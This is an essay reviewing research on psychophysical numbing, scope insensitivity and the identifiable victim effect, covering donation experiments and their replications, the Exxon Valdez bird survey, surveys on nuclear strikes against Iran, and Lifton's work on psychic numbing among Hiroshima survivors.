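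Preferring the small camp can be sensible, because a little clean water could start a riot in a huge, desperate crowd, and people saved from cholera might catch it again. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues checked the students' explanations for these reasons. One student mentioned rioting and seven mentioned infection, but several of those seven used it as an argument for the large camp.

In the second study, 162 students rated the benefit of sending a water-purification plane that could keep about 1,500 people alive. Each student judged all eight versions of the scenario, one camp at a time. On a scale from 0 to 8, the average rating was 6.46 for small camps and 4.54 for large ones. The students would have sent the plane to small camps 93 per cent of the time and to large camps 59 per cent of the time. Only 60 per cent understood that the plane would save about the same number of people in any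 camp, and the researchers excluded the 17 per cent who thought it would save more in a small one.

This study also varied how much help a camp already had, so we can compare the flattening curve with the attraction to percentages. In large camps, the plane raised the share of patients with clean water either from 5 to 7 per cent or from 93 to 95 per cent. Since 1,500 people were 2 per cent of the patients, there must have been about 75,000 patients. On the square-root curve, the late rescue should feel about four times as valuable as the early one, because it reduces a loss that is already small. Participants did prefer late rescues, but only by an average of 5.73 to 5.27, and the preference was no stronger in large camps than in small ones. Even allowing for the crudeness of a rating scale, these results look more like judgments of the percentage saved than feelings that follow a square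 root.

In the third study, 165 students acted as head of a charitable foundation. Three institutions each requested $10 million for a new treatment, each for a different disease. The diseases had killed 15,000, 160,000 and 290,000 people in the previous year, and the students stated the minimum number of lives each treatment must save to deserve the money. Sixty-five per cent required a treatment to save more lives when the disease was more common. Their median was 9,000 lives for the rarest disease, 60,000 for the middle one and 100,000 for the most common, so they were willing to pay about $1,100 per life for the rarest disease and $100 per life for the most common. Another 28 per cent required the same number for all three diseases, with a median of only 100 lives, or $100,000 per life.

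The students then ranked three actual proposals, which would save 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 lives. The proposal that saved the most people saved the smallest percentage. With these figures side by side, a majority ranked the proposals by the number of lives saved, and only about 16 per cent ranked them by percentage. Students who had required the treatment for the common disease to save more lives mostly dropped that standard within minutes. This is encouraging for efforts to improve decisions, but it fits poorly with the suggestion by Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues that the numbing is built into our perceptual systems.

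### The replications by Ziano and colleagues

Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Numbing or sensitization*, repeated the first two studies with far more people. They collected data five times, from a total of 4,799 participants recruited online in the United States and Britain. The two studies produced opposite results.

| Study | Partial eta squared (90% interval) | Camp favoured |
|---|---|---|
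| Original Study 1 | 0.14 (0.02 to 0.28) | Small |
| Replication 1a | 0.06 (0.02 to 0.10) | Large |
| Replication 1b | 0.21 (0.17 to 0.26) | Large |
| Replication 1c | 0.13 (0.08 to 0.17) | Large |
| Original Study 2 | 0.55 (0.45 to 0.62) | Small |
| Replication 2a | 0.62 (0.58 to 0.66) | Small |
| Replication 2b | 0.24 (0.21 to 0.27) | Small |

Partial eta squared is never negative, so the last column gives the direction of each effect. All three replications of the first study found a preference for saving 4,500 people in the *large* camp, which Ziano and colleagues call psychophysical sensitization. Judged by effect size alone, replication 1c would look like an almost perfect success.

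The original Study 1 was never strong evidence, because with only 54 students its interval runs from a small effect to a very large one. The original Study 2 result was much firmer, and it replicated. However, its effect looks especially large partly because every participant in the original judged every camp, which removes general differences in generosity between people from the calculation.

Ziano and colleagues discuss several reasons for the contradiction: whether people evaluate the camps singly or against something else, how the comparison works, their political ideology, how much they know, and whether they put their own country first. Some of these are easy to imagine in Study 1. A person rating a camp of 250,000 in isolation may notice that the plane barely helps, while one choosing between that camp and better roads may notice how much bigger the emergency is. Someone who normally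 puts their own country first might make an exception only for a catastrophe.

If this is right, having more people at risk makes the rescue look like a smaller part of the problem but also makes the problem look more urgent. The task determines which effect is stronger. The second effect is hard to reconcile with Anders's view, because it means that a larger need can move people to respond more.

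Erlandsson (2021), in *Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested*, ran ten experiments with 9,187 participants to test how much it matters whether people see one medical project, rate two side by side or choose between them. Erlandsson explains the method with an older study of second-hand dictionaries. People who saw only one dictionary offered more for a clean copy with 5,000 entries than for a torn one with 10,000. People who saw both offered more for the torn one, because they could judge 10,000 entries against 5,000. In Erlandsson's experiments, the proportion of patients a project could rescue was the easiest feature to judge without a comparison. This fits the success of Study 2, where participants read about one camp at a time, and suggests that numbing is at least partly a difficulty in interpreting numbers.

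### One named child

Charities have long known that it is easier to raise money for one child than for a famine. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect, a greater willingness to help one specified person than unidentified or statistical victims. The effect is hard to isolate because a name and a photograph also give donors information, and they may like what they learn about the child. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, removed that information and found that participants gave more help when the victim had already been determined, even though they learned nothing about the person.

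In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) let people who had just earned money in another experiment give up to $5 of it to Save the Children. Some read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who was desperately poor and in danger of starving. Others read that food shortages were affecting more than three million children in Malawi, along with similar figures for Zambia, Angola and Ethiopia. A third group read both. People who read only about Rokia gave far more than those who read only the statistics, who gave an average of $1.14. Adding the statistics to Rokia's story considerably reduced donations, to an average of $1.43, and the difference between that and $1.14 could easily be chance.

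Small and colleagues also tried to correct the bias by telling people about it. Participants who learned that donors give more to identifiable victims gave less to the identifiable victim, but no more to statistical ones. In a related experiment, some participants first solved arithmetic problems, while others described their feelings about words such as "baby". Those who had done arithmetic gave less to Rokia, the identifiable victim, but the exercise made no difference to gifts for statistical victims. Small and colleagues concluded that thinking carefully reduces sympathy for identifiable victims without increasing it for statistical ones.

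In these experiments the child differed from the statistics in being both alone and identified. Tehila Kogut and Ilana Ritov tested these two factors separately in several studies published in 2005. They told participants about either one sick child or a group of eight whose lives depended on an expensive drug, with the same total cost for one as for eight. In one study, according to Slovic, people gave far more to a single child than to the group of eight that the child came from. But when Kogut and Ritov asked people to choose between one child and the other seven, 69 per cent chose the seven. As with the research grants, people took more account of the number when they compared the options directly.

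In another study by Kogut and Ritov, with about 28 students per condition, adding a name and picture raised hypothetical donations to a single child by nearly half. Adding names and pictures lowered donations to the group of eight by about a third, though this drop could have been due to chance. Kogut and Ritov inferred that identification increases donations only when there is one victim, and that people form a clear impression of an individual but only a blurred one of a group.

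Slovic's claim that feeling begins to fall at two victims depends on an experiment with Daniel Västfjäll and Ellen Peters. Swedish students could donate to Rokia, to a boy called Moussa, or to both children. They felt less positive about giving to the pair and gave less. Feelings and donations were fairly closely correlated for a single child (0.52) but much less so for the pair (0.19). Västfjäll, Peters, Slovic and another colleague developed this work in a 2014 paper on "compassion fade", a fall in sympathy or help as the number of people in need rises. A 2019 meta-analysis by Butts and colleagues, which combined the results of many experiments, also supported the effect.

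### Larger samples, smaller effects

A meta-analysis can combine only reported results, and experiments that find an effect are easier to publish than those that don't. Research on identifiable victims shows how much this can matter. Lee and Feeley combined 41 results in 2016 and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying a victim and receiving help, so identification accounted for about 0.25 per cent of the variation in what people gave. Majumder, Tai and colleagues point out in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (2024) that the three largest studies in the collection found almost no effect.

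Maier and colleagues then reanalysed the same results with a method that corrects for publication bias, and the estimated effect fell to 0.002. But Replication Index's *Closer to Zero Does Not Mean Closer to the Truth* argues that this method can pull real effects towards zero, so an estimate near zero is not by itself evidence that no effect exists.

Maier and colleagues repeated the work that Small, Loewenstein and Slovic reported in *Sympathy and callousness* and found no identifiable victim effect. FORRT's public database of replications gives the partial eta squared as 0.000, with an interval that reaches only to 0.003, and records no other attempt. This result also affects the discouraging finding that teaching donors about the bias made them give less. If people do not favour the identified victim, there is no bias to correct. The teaching finding may be real, but it comes from experiments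 whose central result did not replicate.

Majumder and colleagues repeated Kogut and Ritov's study with 2,003 Americans, of whom 1,835 remained after planned exclusions. Participants imagined that they had just earned $5 and said how much of it they would give. They offered an average of $2.75 to one identified child and $2.72 to eight identified children. When the children were unidentified, the averages were $2.85 for one and $2.70 for eight. The interaction between identification and the number of children had a partial eta squared of 0.062 in the original study and 0.00 in the replication. Participants offered less and felt less distress when the children had Russian names and were described as Russian, so the experiment could detect a difference in sympathy even though the number of children did not produce one.

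Majumder and colleagues name several weaknesses in the replication. Their participants were Americans recruited online, whereas Kogut and Ritov had tested students in Jerusalem. Kogut and Ritov had also let people name any amount, but the replication capped gifts at $5. The cap matters because someone who would give $3 to save one child could not give $24 to save eight, and over a third of participants in one condition chose the maximum. They may have given no more because of the cap, not because they felt no more concern. Also, both versions of the story asked for the same total, $500,000, so giving equally to each was not obviously foolish, although saving eight children for that sum is a much better bargain than saving one.

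Other recent experiments raise similar doubts. Majumder and colleagues list studies in which eight children aroused more compassion than one, three adults attracted more help than one, and people gave a larger share of their money when more children were affected. In another study, empathy depended on how much pain each person suffered but not on how many people there were. Majumder and colleagues chose these studies to show that the findings are mixed, so the list isn't a fair count of how often experiments find compassion fade, but it does show that the effect is less dependable than its name suggests.

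Culture may be part of the explanation. Kogut, Slovic and Västfjäll (2015), in *Scope insensitivity in helping decisions*, led some participants to think in a more collectivist way, putting the group ahead of the individual, before asking them to donate. These participants gave similar amounts to single victims and to groups. If a short exercise can remove the preference for one victim, that preference is unlikely to be the kind of fixed limit on human feeling that Anders took the Promethean gap to be.

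### Ceiling, decline or no reaction

Of Anders's three readings, the ceiling has the most support. Several large experiments found that people felt and gave about as much for one victim as for several. Majumder and colleagues still find this peculiar, because a bigger problem ought to call for a bigger response. But the experiments compared only small numbers, from one victim to eight, and some of the support may come from answer scales with low maximums. On the square-root curve, eight lives should feel worth nearly three times as much as one, and a question that caps answers at $5 could easily hide most of that difference. The experiment on wars suggests there is no ceiling, since the perceived size of a war kept growing with its death toll, though people can see that one war is larger than another without feeling any worse about it.

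The case that compassion declines as the number of victims grows looked much stronger in 2007 than it does today. It depended on the studies of Rokia and Moussa and of the eight sick children, and the largest direct test of the sick-children study found no decline. Compassion may still decline slightly in some settings, such as when an appeal makes an open-ended request and offers no comparison. The decline would have to be much steeper to support Anders's rule that the more boundless the deed, the smaller the hindrance.

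None of these studies supports the claim that people do not react at all. Slovic's collapsing curve falls almost to zero at large numbers, but he inferred that part from the world's indifference to genocide, which he acknowledges also has political causes. In the experiments, people who read about millions of hungry Africans still gave money, and most would have sent a plane to the largest camps. These responses were well above zero, though too small for the need.

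The most reliable finding here, from Study 2, is that people place less value on saving 1,500 lives in a large camp than in a small one, and it doesn't match any of the three readings. Participants rated the value of the help, and nobody asked them how they felt about the camp. A participant could have been far more horrified by the large camp and still have thought that the plane would do more good in the small one.

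### Donors and people who kill

Donors can reasonably wonder whether their gift will make any difference, and a large disaster makes this doubt worse. A bomber crew doesn't have this doubt, because the bomb does all the damage it was built to do, and the attack doesn't seem insignificant even when the city has 100,000 people.

So donations cannot show whether people would refuse to carry out an attack more or less often as the number of victims rose. Surveys that ask people to approve or reject a nuclear strike come closer to measuring this, but the respondents cannot launch one.

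A calculation can still show what psychophysical numbing would mean for someone who kills. Suppose that the felt size of a death toll follows the square-root curve and that a commander considers each new attack as an addition to the deaths so far. If nobody has died yet, an attack that kills 100,000 people adds about 316 units to the felt size of the toll. If the war has already killed 50 million, the same attack adds about 7. The commander would then find it much easier to launch the attack at the end of a long war than at the beginning, even though his horror at the total had kept growing.

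## Scope insensitivity, from oiled birds to nuclear strikes

### A pattern in answers

Researchers cannot directly observe how large a death toll feels to a commander or anyone else, so they measure what people pay, choose or mark on a scale. They often find scope insensitivity, meaning that a judgement or payment changes little or not at all when the size of the problem changes greatly. In *Scope Insensitivity*, Dickert, Västfjäll and colleagues (2015) use the term for a weak response to the number of human lives at risk. Economists also apply it to lakes, forests and birds.

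Scope insensitivity describes people's answers, and numbing is only one possible explanation for them. Someone who would pay the same $50 to protect a small wood or a large one may feel the same about both, have only $50 to spare, or not have noticed the difference in size. Actual aid is also hard to interpret. Dickert and colleagues compare two disasters of 2010, an earthquake in Haiti that affected about 3 million people and a flood in Pakistan that affected about 20 million. Haiti received more than $3 billion and Pakistan $2.2 billion, which is roughly $1,000 per affected person in Haiti and $110 in Pakistan. They warn that these sums are a poor guide to how much donors valued each life, since aid may have been easier to get in Pakistan or may have achieved more there.

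### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

The best-known demonstration of scope insensitivity came from the dispute over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. Exxon hired a team at the Research Triangle Institute in North Carolina to examine the survey method that Alaska was likely to use against the company. A team member had read in a newspaper that more birds died from landing in waste-oil ponds in the middle of the country than from the spill. The ponds made a good survey subject because they were easy to explain and less emotional than the spill.

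For *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation* (1992), Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues recruited 1,205 adults at two shopping malls in suburban Atlanta. Each filled in a booklet about migratory waterfowl and a proposed federal rule that would make owners cover their ponds with wire netting, a cost that oil companies would pass on in higher prices. Participants stated the most their household would agree to pay each year for the nets. The booklet's three versions differed only in how many birds the nets would save.

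| Birds saved each year | Share of the region's 8.5 million birds, as the booklet put it | Mean payment | Median payment | Mean payment per bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | Much less than 1 per cent | $80 | $25 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | Less than 1 per cent | $78 | $25 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | About 2 per cent | $88 | $25 | 0.04 cents |

If households had paid in proportion to the number of birds, the mean for 200,000 would have been $8,000. Even if payments had followed the square-root curve, the mean would have been $800.

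These results are compatible with a weak response to the number of birds, but not with anything near a proportional one. The means come from 855 usable answers, which varied widely, and a 95 per cent interval for the difference between the smallest and largest programmes runs from about −$21 to +$37. In one of the statistical models that Desvousges and colleagues fitted, the mean was $123 for 200,000 birds and $81 for 2,000, a difference on the edge of significance.

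In a companion survey of 1,607 shoppers, some read about a programme to limit the damage from small oil spills, and others read about one that covered large spills too. When participants named their own price, they offered less on average for the broader programme, with a mean of $95 for all spills and $144 for small spills alone. In another part of the survey, people accepted or refused a fixed price. Thirty-four per cent of those asked to pay $1,000 a year agreed, but only 3 per cent of the people who named their own price went that high. Answers that depend this much on how the question is asked are a poor measure of how people feel about nature.

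William Desvousges had expected the bird survey to pass the test easily, but he and his colleagues concluded that such surveys were not accurate enough to decide what a polluter should pay. In 1993, an expert panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration cited the study and recommended that any such survey be required to show that its answers respond to the size of the damage.

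### One typical bird, or a good deed

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman thought that people who read about thousands of dying birds picture a single exhausted bird, soaked in oil and unable to escape. In his account, the feeling this picture arouses determines how much money they offer to save the birds. They picture the same thing for 2,000 birds as for 200,000, so they offer the same amount. Kahneman called this judgement by prototype, because one typical case stands in for the whole group.

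Kahneman's explanation is the closest to Anders of all those that came out of the bird dispute, since both men thought that the mind pictures much less than the facts contain. But in Anders's account people try to imagine a hundred thousand deaths and fail, while in Kahneman's they may never try, because picturing one bird is enough to answer the question. A person could also be insensitive to scope without being numb, crying over the birds but still offering the same amount for any number of them.

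Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch had earlier proposed a different explanation. In a 1992 paper, they argued that people who say they would pay for a public good are buying moral satisfaction, the pleasant sense of having contributed to a good cause. Contributing to a small cause can provide about as much of this satisfaction as contributing to a larger one that includes it. As evidence, they had one group rate how satisfying it would be to contribute to various causes, and the ratings predicted how much other people offered to pay. If they were right, the shoppers in Atlanta may have understood the number of birds but based their offers on the satisfaction of contributing.

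Both accounts predict that payments will stay flat as the number of birds rises, so the bird survey can't show which is right. A better test would keep the number of birds fixed and vary how vividly their deaths are described. Under the prototype account, a more upsetting description should raise payments, whereas under the moral satisfaction account payments might not change as long as the cause seemed equally worthy.

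A simpler explanation is that some shoppers were estimating what the nets would cost. Desvousges and colleagues noticed in trial runs that people often did this instead of saying what the programme was worth to them. They added a sentence in bold type to discourage it, but that may not have worked on everyone. The nets would cost the same however many birds landed on the ponds, so a shopper who was estimating the cost would have been right to ignore the number of birds.

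### The economists' objections

Richard Carson, an economist who had worked on Alaska's survey of the *Exxon Valdez* damage, became a leading defender of the method. Researchers on both sides of this argument had worked for a party to the dispute, so their funding is no reason to believe one side over the other.

Carson and other defenders criticised the quality of the bird survey because shoppers filled in the booklet alone, with no interviewer to make sure they had taken in the key number. The percentages made this worse, because "much less than 1 per cent", "less than 1 per cent" and "about 2 per cent" all sound very small, although the exact shares, 0.02, 0.2 and 2.4 per cent, span more than a hundredfold range. People who judged by percentages, as many participants in the refugee-camp studies seem to have done, had little reason to pay more for the largest programme. The team had included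 percentages because people in earlier discussion groups worked them out anyway.

It can also be sensible to value each addition less than the last. Dickert and colleagues accept this for ordinary goods but not for lives, and the distinction seems right. A second coat is worth less to someone who already has one, but the second person rescued from a flood has as much to lose as the first. Birds are a less clear case, because many people care more about the population than about each bird in it. But the value of each extra bird would have to fall extremely steeply to explain the Atlanta results. The first 2,000 birds would be worth $80 a year to the average household, and the next 198,000 only $8 more in total. Concern for the population also doesn't explain why anyone would pay $80 to save 2,000 birds out of 8.5 million.

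The defenders' strongest evidence was Carson's review of other surveys by economists, most of which had found that people offered significantly more for larger programmes. The bird study is famous partly because its result was so extreme. Desvousges and two co-authors replied in 2012 that a difference can be statistically significant and still be much too small. If people offer $50 to protect one lake and $55 to protect ten, a large enough survey will detect the extra $5, but few would call that an adequate response to nine more lakes.

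Kevin Boyle, a member of the original team, wrote in a 2010 foreword to the study by Desvousges and colleagues that it was still difficult to tell whether answers to such surveys vary with the size of the problem. In the evidence as a whole, people usually offer somewhat more money for a larger benefit, but how much more depends heavily on how researchers ask.

### Two sizes side by side

In the bird survey, each shopper saw only one number. Boyle pointed out that this is a harder test than people face in a shop, where they can compare the alternatives and decide how much extra the larger one is worth. Economists have since moved towards choice experiments, in which participants pick one of several programmes that differ in size and price. Boyle cites a comparison by Vivien Foster and Susana Mourato in which this method produced more sensitivity to size than the older kind of survey.

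As with the second-hand dictionaries, a comparison makes the number easier to judge. Hardly anyone knows whether 20,000 dead birds is a lot, but people can see that it is ten times as many as 2,000. Psychologists call it "separate evaluation" when people judge options one at a time and "joint evaluation" when they judge them together. Joint evaluation may also exaggerate people's sensitivity, since it shows them which feature the researcher is varying.

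People sometimes choose to save fewer lives even when they can compare the options. Dickert and colleagues showed 41 participants in Vienna three graphs of how aid could grow with the number of hungry people, and most preferred the straight line, on which every person counts equally. The same participants then chose between feeding 102 of 115 starving people and 105 of 247. About two-thirds of those who answered chose to feed the 102. The contrast between the proportions fed, 89 and 43 per cent, is much more striking than the difference of three people.

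Joint evaluation is closer to the position of a minister choosing between two programmes, and separate evaluation to that of a citizen who hears about one famine or war at a time, but neither shows what people really value.

### Numbing and the war planners

Studies of what people would pay to protect birds don't directly address Anders's worry, which was how easily people could kill. Slovic and Lin (2020), in *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, apply the research on numbing to people who plan nuclear attacks. The laws of war forbid an attack if the harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, but they do not define "excessive", so a planner has to weigh one against the other. If the felt value of civilian lives levels off or falls as their number grows, a well-meaning planner may give millions of deaths too little weight and approve the attack, sincerely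 believing that it is lawful.

Slovic and Lin cite the history of American war planning as evidence. According to the military analyst Daniel Ellsberg, the expected death toll of the US nuclear war plan rose from about 15 million in 1955 to more than 200 million in 1961. The toll rose because the air force was replacing its atomic bombs with hydrogen bombs and planners assigned the new weapons to essentially the same, steadily growing list of targets, without anyone deciding that so many more people needed to die. In a September 1961 briefing, President Kennedy heard that sparing cities would somewhat reduce casualties, but that this had little practical meaning as a humanitarian measure because many millions would die anyway.

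The briefing is a good example of scope insensitivity at the top of a government, since "many millions" can cover tolls that differ by tens of millions. But neither case shows what the planners felt. They may have been numb, or horrified but convinced that the plan was necessary to deter the Soviet Union. Ellsberg's description also fits Anders's account of divided labour, in which the toll could grow more than tenfold without anyone having to feel anything about it.

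Slovic and Lin also recall that in 1981 the negotiation expert Roger Fisher proposed implanting the code for a nuclear attack near a volunteer's heart, so that the president would have to kill one person by hand before killing millions. Some people objected that this would take an innocent life, and others that the president might then never respond. Their reactions support Anders's remark that pressing a button is easier than killing an individual, but the remark and the proposal both compare killings that differ in method as well as in the number of victims.

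### A nuclear strike on Iran

An experiment by the political scientists Sagan and Valentino, reported in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), comes closer to separating the number of victims from the way they die. They asked Americans to imagine that Iran had attacked the United States in response to economic sanctions, and that a ground war was under way. Marching on Tehran would kill an estimated 20,000 American soldiers. The president could instead drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to force a surrender. Some participants read that the bomb would kill 100,000 civilians, and others that it would kill 2 million.

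Sagan and Valentino asked people which option they preferred and whether they would approve if the president chose the bomb. *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives*, in The National Interest, reports both results. At 100,000 deaths, 55.6 per cent preferred the strike, but at 2 million fewer than half did. Approval was just over 59 per cent in both cases. Sagan told an audience at Harvard that the difference in approval was statistically insignificant but politically very significant, according to The Harvard Crimson (2017). Approving a decision that a president has already made is easier than choosing it oneself, which may be why the larger toll changed only people's preferences.

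Slovic and Lin take the experiment as a sign that the American public is numb to the consequences of nuclear war, but the participants' own explanations suggest that many were angry. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* quotes supporters of the strike who described Iranians as fanatics or cockroaches and wanted to teach them a lesson. CISAC's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, a summary from Sagan's research centre at Stanford, reports that people seemed more inclined to see civilian deaths as retribution, and the victims as complicit, when more deaths were expected. People who need a stronger excuse for a larger toll must have noticed that it is larger. Slovic and Lin themselves write that intense anger and hatred accompany much of the mass killing in war. The anger of these participants, who had seen no fighting, is evidence against Anders's prediction that an atomic war would involve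 less hatred than any war before it.

### When people can compare the strikes

In *When Our Minds Go Nuclear*, Slovic, Peterson and colleagues (2026) repeated the Iran scenario in a 2024 online survey of 2,957 Americans. They varied the number of soldiers at risk as well as the number of civilians. Each participant first chose between continuing the ground war and launching a single nuclear strike. On average, 31.6 per cent chose a strike that would kill 100,000 civilians and 27.6 per cent chose one that would kill 2 million, so twenty times as many deaths reduced support by only four percentage points.

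That average combines groups that responded differently to the death toll. When the scenario did not mention American losses, about one person in seven chose the strike, whichever toll they had read. When 40,000 soldiers were at risk, 50 per cent chose the strike that would kill 100,000 and only 35.9 per cent chose the one that would kill 2 million. Several participants explained that they had compared the two death tolls, and one found five Iranians for each American easier to accept than the much higher ratio of the larger strike. These people took the number of civilians into account, but as a proportion, much as others had judged the refugee camps.

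The study also tested psychophysical numbing. In one version, the strike would save 8,000 soldiers by reducing expected losses from 8,000 to zero. In another, it would save the same number by reducing losses from 20,000 to 12,000, and fewer people supported it. The flattening curve predicts this, though people may also find it especially attractive to eliminate losses entirely.

The number of victims mattered a great deal once people could compare the two strikes. Later in the survey, all participants could choose between the ground war, the smaller strike and the larger one. Only 4 or 5 per cent chose the larger strike, which would kill 2 million people. Those who chose a strike preferred the smaller one by about seven to one.

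The comparison made some participants more willing to use nuclear weapons. Among those who had first seen only the larger strike, support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6 to 40 per cent, mainly because 169 people who had preferred the ground war switched to the smaller strike, which would kill 100,000 civilians. One of them called it "kind of like a bargain". Overall support hardly changed among participants who had started with the smaller strike. Joint evaluation makes people value birds more consistently, but it can also make killing 100,000 civilians look moderate. Slovic, Peterson and colleagues worry that a president who receives a list of nuclear options will make the same comparison, and they recommend that such lists always include a serious non-nuclear option.

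### Whether a larger toll hinders less

Anders's rule, "The more boundless the deeds, the smaller the hindrance", implies that support for a strike should rise with the number of people it would kill. It did not rise in either experiment. Sagan and Valentino found equal approval for the smaller and larger strikes, and a lower preference for the larger one. In the 2024 survey, the higher death toll reduced support slightly on average, and considerably when many soldiers were at risk. The only apparent exception was a lead of one percentage point for the larger strike when the scenario left out American losses, which could easily be due to chance.

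A few people did move in the direction that Anders described. In the 2024 survey, 45 participants who had first chosen to kill 100,000 people switched to killing 2 million when that became an option. Many of them wanted to punish Iran and chose the larger number because it was larger, so they were not failing to take in the size of the deed.

A weaker version of the rule, that a larger toll deters people only slightly more than a smaller one, fits the results much better. The surveys also show that such tolls do deter some people. About 70 per cent of the choices in 2024 were for the ground war. Some participants gave moral reasons, and others feared escalation or hostility from the rest of the world. In a separate survey reported by UMass Amherst, 62 per cent of respondents who wanted limits on nuclear weapons supported using them only in retaliation for a nuclear strike on Americans, a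 rule that people can follow without imagining any deaths.

Anders could object that even the lowest death toll in the experiments was too high. He thought people might be able to imagine ten deaths, so he would expect them to respond in much the same way to 100,000 and 2 million, both far more than they could imagine. A fairer test would vary the toll from one civilian upwards. Presumably nearly everyone would approve of a bomb that killed one civilian and saved 20,000 soldiers, and support would fall as the toll grew, which is the opposite of what Anders predicted.

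But that guess is about what people consider justified, and someone who approves of killing one civilian to save 20,000 soldiers might still be unable to do it. Stanford News (2017) quotes Sagan and Valentino's warning that a thought experiment cannot recreate the urgency and emotion of 1945. They believed real war would make people more willing to use the bomb than their survey suggested. It might also make some people less willing, if they had to give the order themselves.

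## Numbness as a defence

People who seem unmoved by the prospect of nuclear war may be unable to feel anything on that scale, as Anders thought, or they may be avoiding the feeling. The two groups would look equally calm in a survey, but the second could feel more if they stopped avoiding it. Robert Jay Lifton gave the best-known account of this defensive numbness.

### How survivors closed off

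Lifton spent six months in Hiroshima in 1962 and interviewed 75 survivors at length. He picked about half of them at random from an official list, and the rest because they were active in working on problems the bomb had left. He taped most of the interviews and looked for themes that many survivors shared.

Many survivors told Lifton that they had stopped feeling within minutes or even seconds of the explosion. They could see the dead and injured around them and knew that something terrible had happened, but they had no emotional response to it. Lifton called this "psychic closing-off". He thought it worked partly as denial, as if the survivor had reasoned, "If I feel nothing, then death is not taking place." It also protected people from feeling completely helpless, because someone who shuts out an event does not feel overwhelmed by it. In his view, survivors went through a brief symbolic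 death to avoid a permanent physical or mental death.

For some survivors the closing-off outlasted the emergency, and Lifton called this more lasting loss of feeling "psychic numbing". It could last partly because the danger in Hiroshima did not end in August 1945, so survivors never reached a point when it was obviously safe to start feeling again. Writing for the Hiroshima Peace Media Center, Lifton described a "lifelong encounter with death", which began with the bodies in the streets, continued with radiation sickness, and returned decades later as leukaemia and other cancers. Kubo, the psychologist he met in Hiroshima, had similarly told him that the disaster had no clear end for people who might fall ill at any time.

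These survivors seem to have been holding feelings back rather than lacking them. The calm that Kubo noticed in them could give way to great anxiety. In *War Begets War* (2025), an interview by Crawford and Evangelista, Lifton described a similar alternation between numbness and anxiety in post-traumatic stress disorder, with flashbacks that can take a veteran back into the war. If these people had reached the limit of what they could feel, the return of so much feeling would be hard to explain.

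Not every survivor went numb. Lifton told Michigan Public (2023) that after severe trauma people "either close down or open out". Because he had sought out active survivors, his interviews cannot show how common each response was. He was also asking people to remember what they had felt during a few minutes of extreme confusion seventeen years earlier.

Lifton noticed a milder version of closing-off in himself. The first interviews left him shocked and exhausted, but within days, hearing about the same horrors affected him less. This suggests that a person can become numb without having been in the bombing, though people also respond less to almost anything they meet repeatedly.

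### Planners and a threatened public

Lifton's interviews with survivors led him to study the people who had made the weapon or argued for it. He wanted to know how strategists could keep planning for more nuclear weapons when they knew what those weapons would do. In *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction*, Lifton (1987) suggested that they do so through "doubling", in which a person forms a second self, fairly independent of the first, that takes part in killing or in plans for it. The idea came from his research on Nazi doctors, although he stressed that he was not equating strategists with them.

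The strategist's "nuclear weapons self" keeps away both the fear of death and guilt. Lifton thought strategists still had a conscience but transferred it to the work itself, so they could feel morally obliged to build a better weapon without dwelling on the people it would kill. Money and prestige make this easier, and so do colleagues, because anyone who wants to remain credible in the group has to accept its assumptions, such as the evil of the Soviet Union.

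Lifton's strategist resembles the conscientious worker in Anders's account of divided labour, but the strategist knows the expected death toll and has to keep that knowledge from affecting him. Anders's worker may never see what he is contributing to, so he needs no defence against it. Outside working hours, the strategist might therefore have nightmares or sudden doubts that the worker would not. Lifton offered doubling as a clue, drawn from his work on people other than strategists, so this claim is weaker than his claim about survivors.

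Lifton also applied psychic numbing to the public. In *Beyond psychic numbing* (1982), he moved from the lesson of Hiroshima to the psychological effects of stockpiling nuclear weapons, and placed his hope in growing public awareness. Forty years later, he and Carroll, a writer and critic of nuclear weapons, discussed Russia's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine. Lifton said that people are never as complacent as they appear. He thought the image of nuclear holocaust had never left them, but that they had more or less suppressed it, and that authorities often encouraged this.

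As an example of such encouragement, Lifton described a panel of psychiatrists and other professionals that advised the American government in 1956. The panel warned that stressing the danger of annihilation would make people want to avoid nuclear war, whatever that required. It recommended calm local discussions and fewer images of disaster. These professionals evidently thought the public could become very frightened, which is some evidence against Anders's claim that people were unable to fear the bomb. But officials showed little enthusiasm for the discussions, so the plan can hardly explain why the public stayed calm.

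The idea is difficult to extend from survivors to the public. A survivor closed off from burned bodies, screams and the smell of the dead, whereas someone in Ohio in 1956 had read a newspaper article and perhaps seen some photographs. If the article aroused little feeling, the reader had nothing to close off from. In Scientific American's *Twins of the Apocalypse*, Lifton suggested that images of Hiroshima had conveyed some of the survivors' experience to people elsewhere, who came to share the survivors' doubt that nature would keep human beings alive. Pictures can upset people, but Lifton's interviews were with survivors, so they are not direct evidence of what the public felt.

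A better defence of the extension is that people can avoid feelings they have not yet had. Someone may turn off the television because they expect the next report to distress them. They need only expect distress, as most people probably do about nuclear war. But this is a different process from the one in Hiroshima, where people were already surrounded by the horror and did not choose to stop feeling.

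Columbia University's *Dr. Robert Jay Lifton* quotes a book by Lifton and Greg Mitchell, which argues that Americans have needed to avoid any sense of moral culpability for Hiroshima. Surveys, however, have generally found that the typical American thought the bombing was necessary and proper. Lifton could reply that this belief is how Americans avoid the guilt, but if both signs of guilt and their absence support his theory, no survey could count against it.

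Later writers have stretched the term even further. Lemeshko, in *Psychic Numbing and Climate Change*, quotes the sociologist Kari Norgaard on Norwegians who know about climate change but carry on as usual. She wrote that their numbing comes "not from the traumatic event but from the crisis of meaning". This may describe Norway well, but because no traumatic event is involved, this numbing has little in common with the numbing at Hiroshima apart from outward calm.

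### Powerless, or thinking about something else

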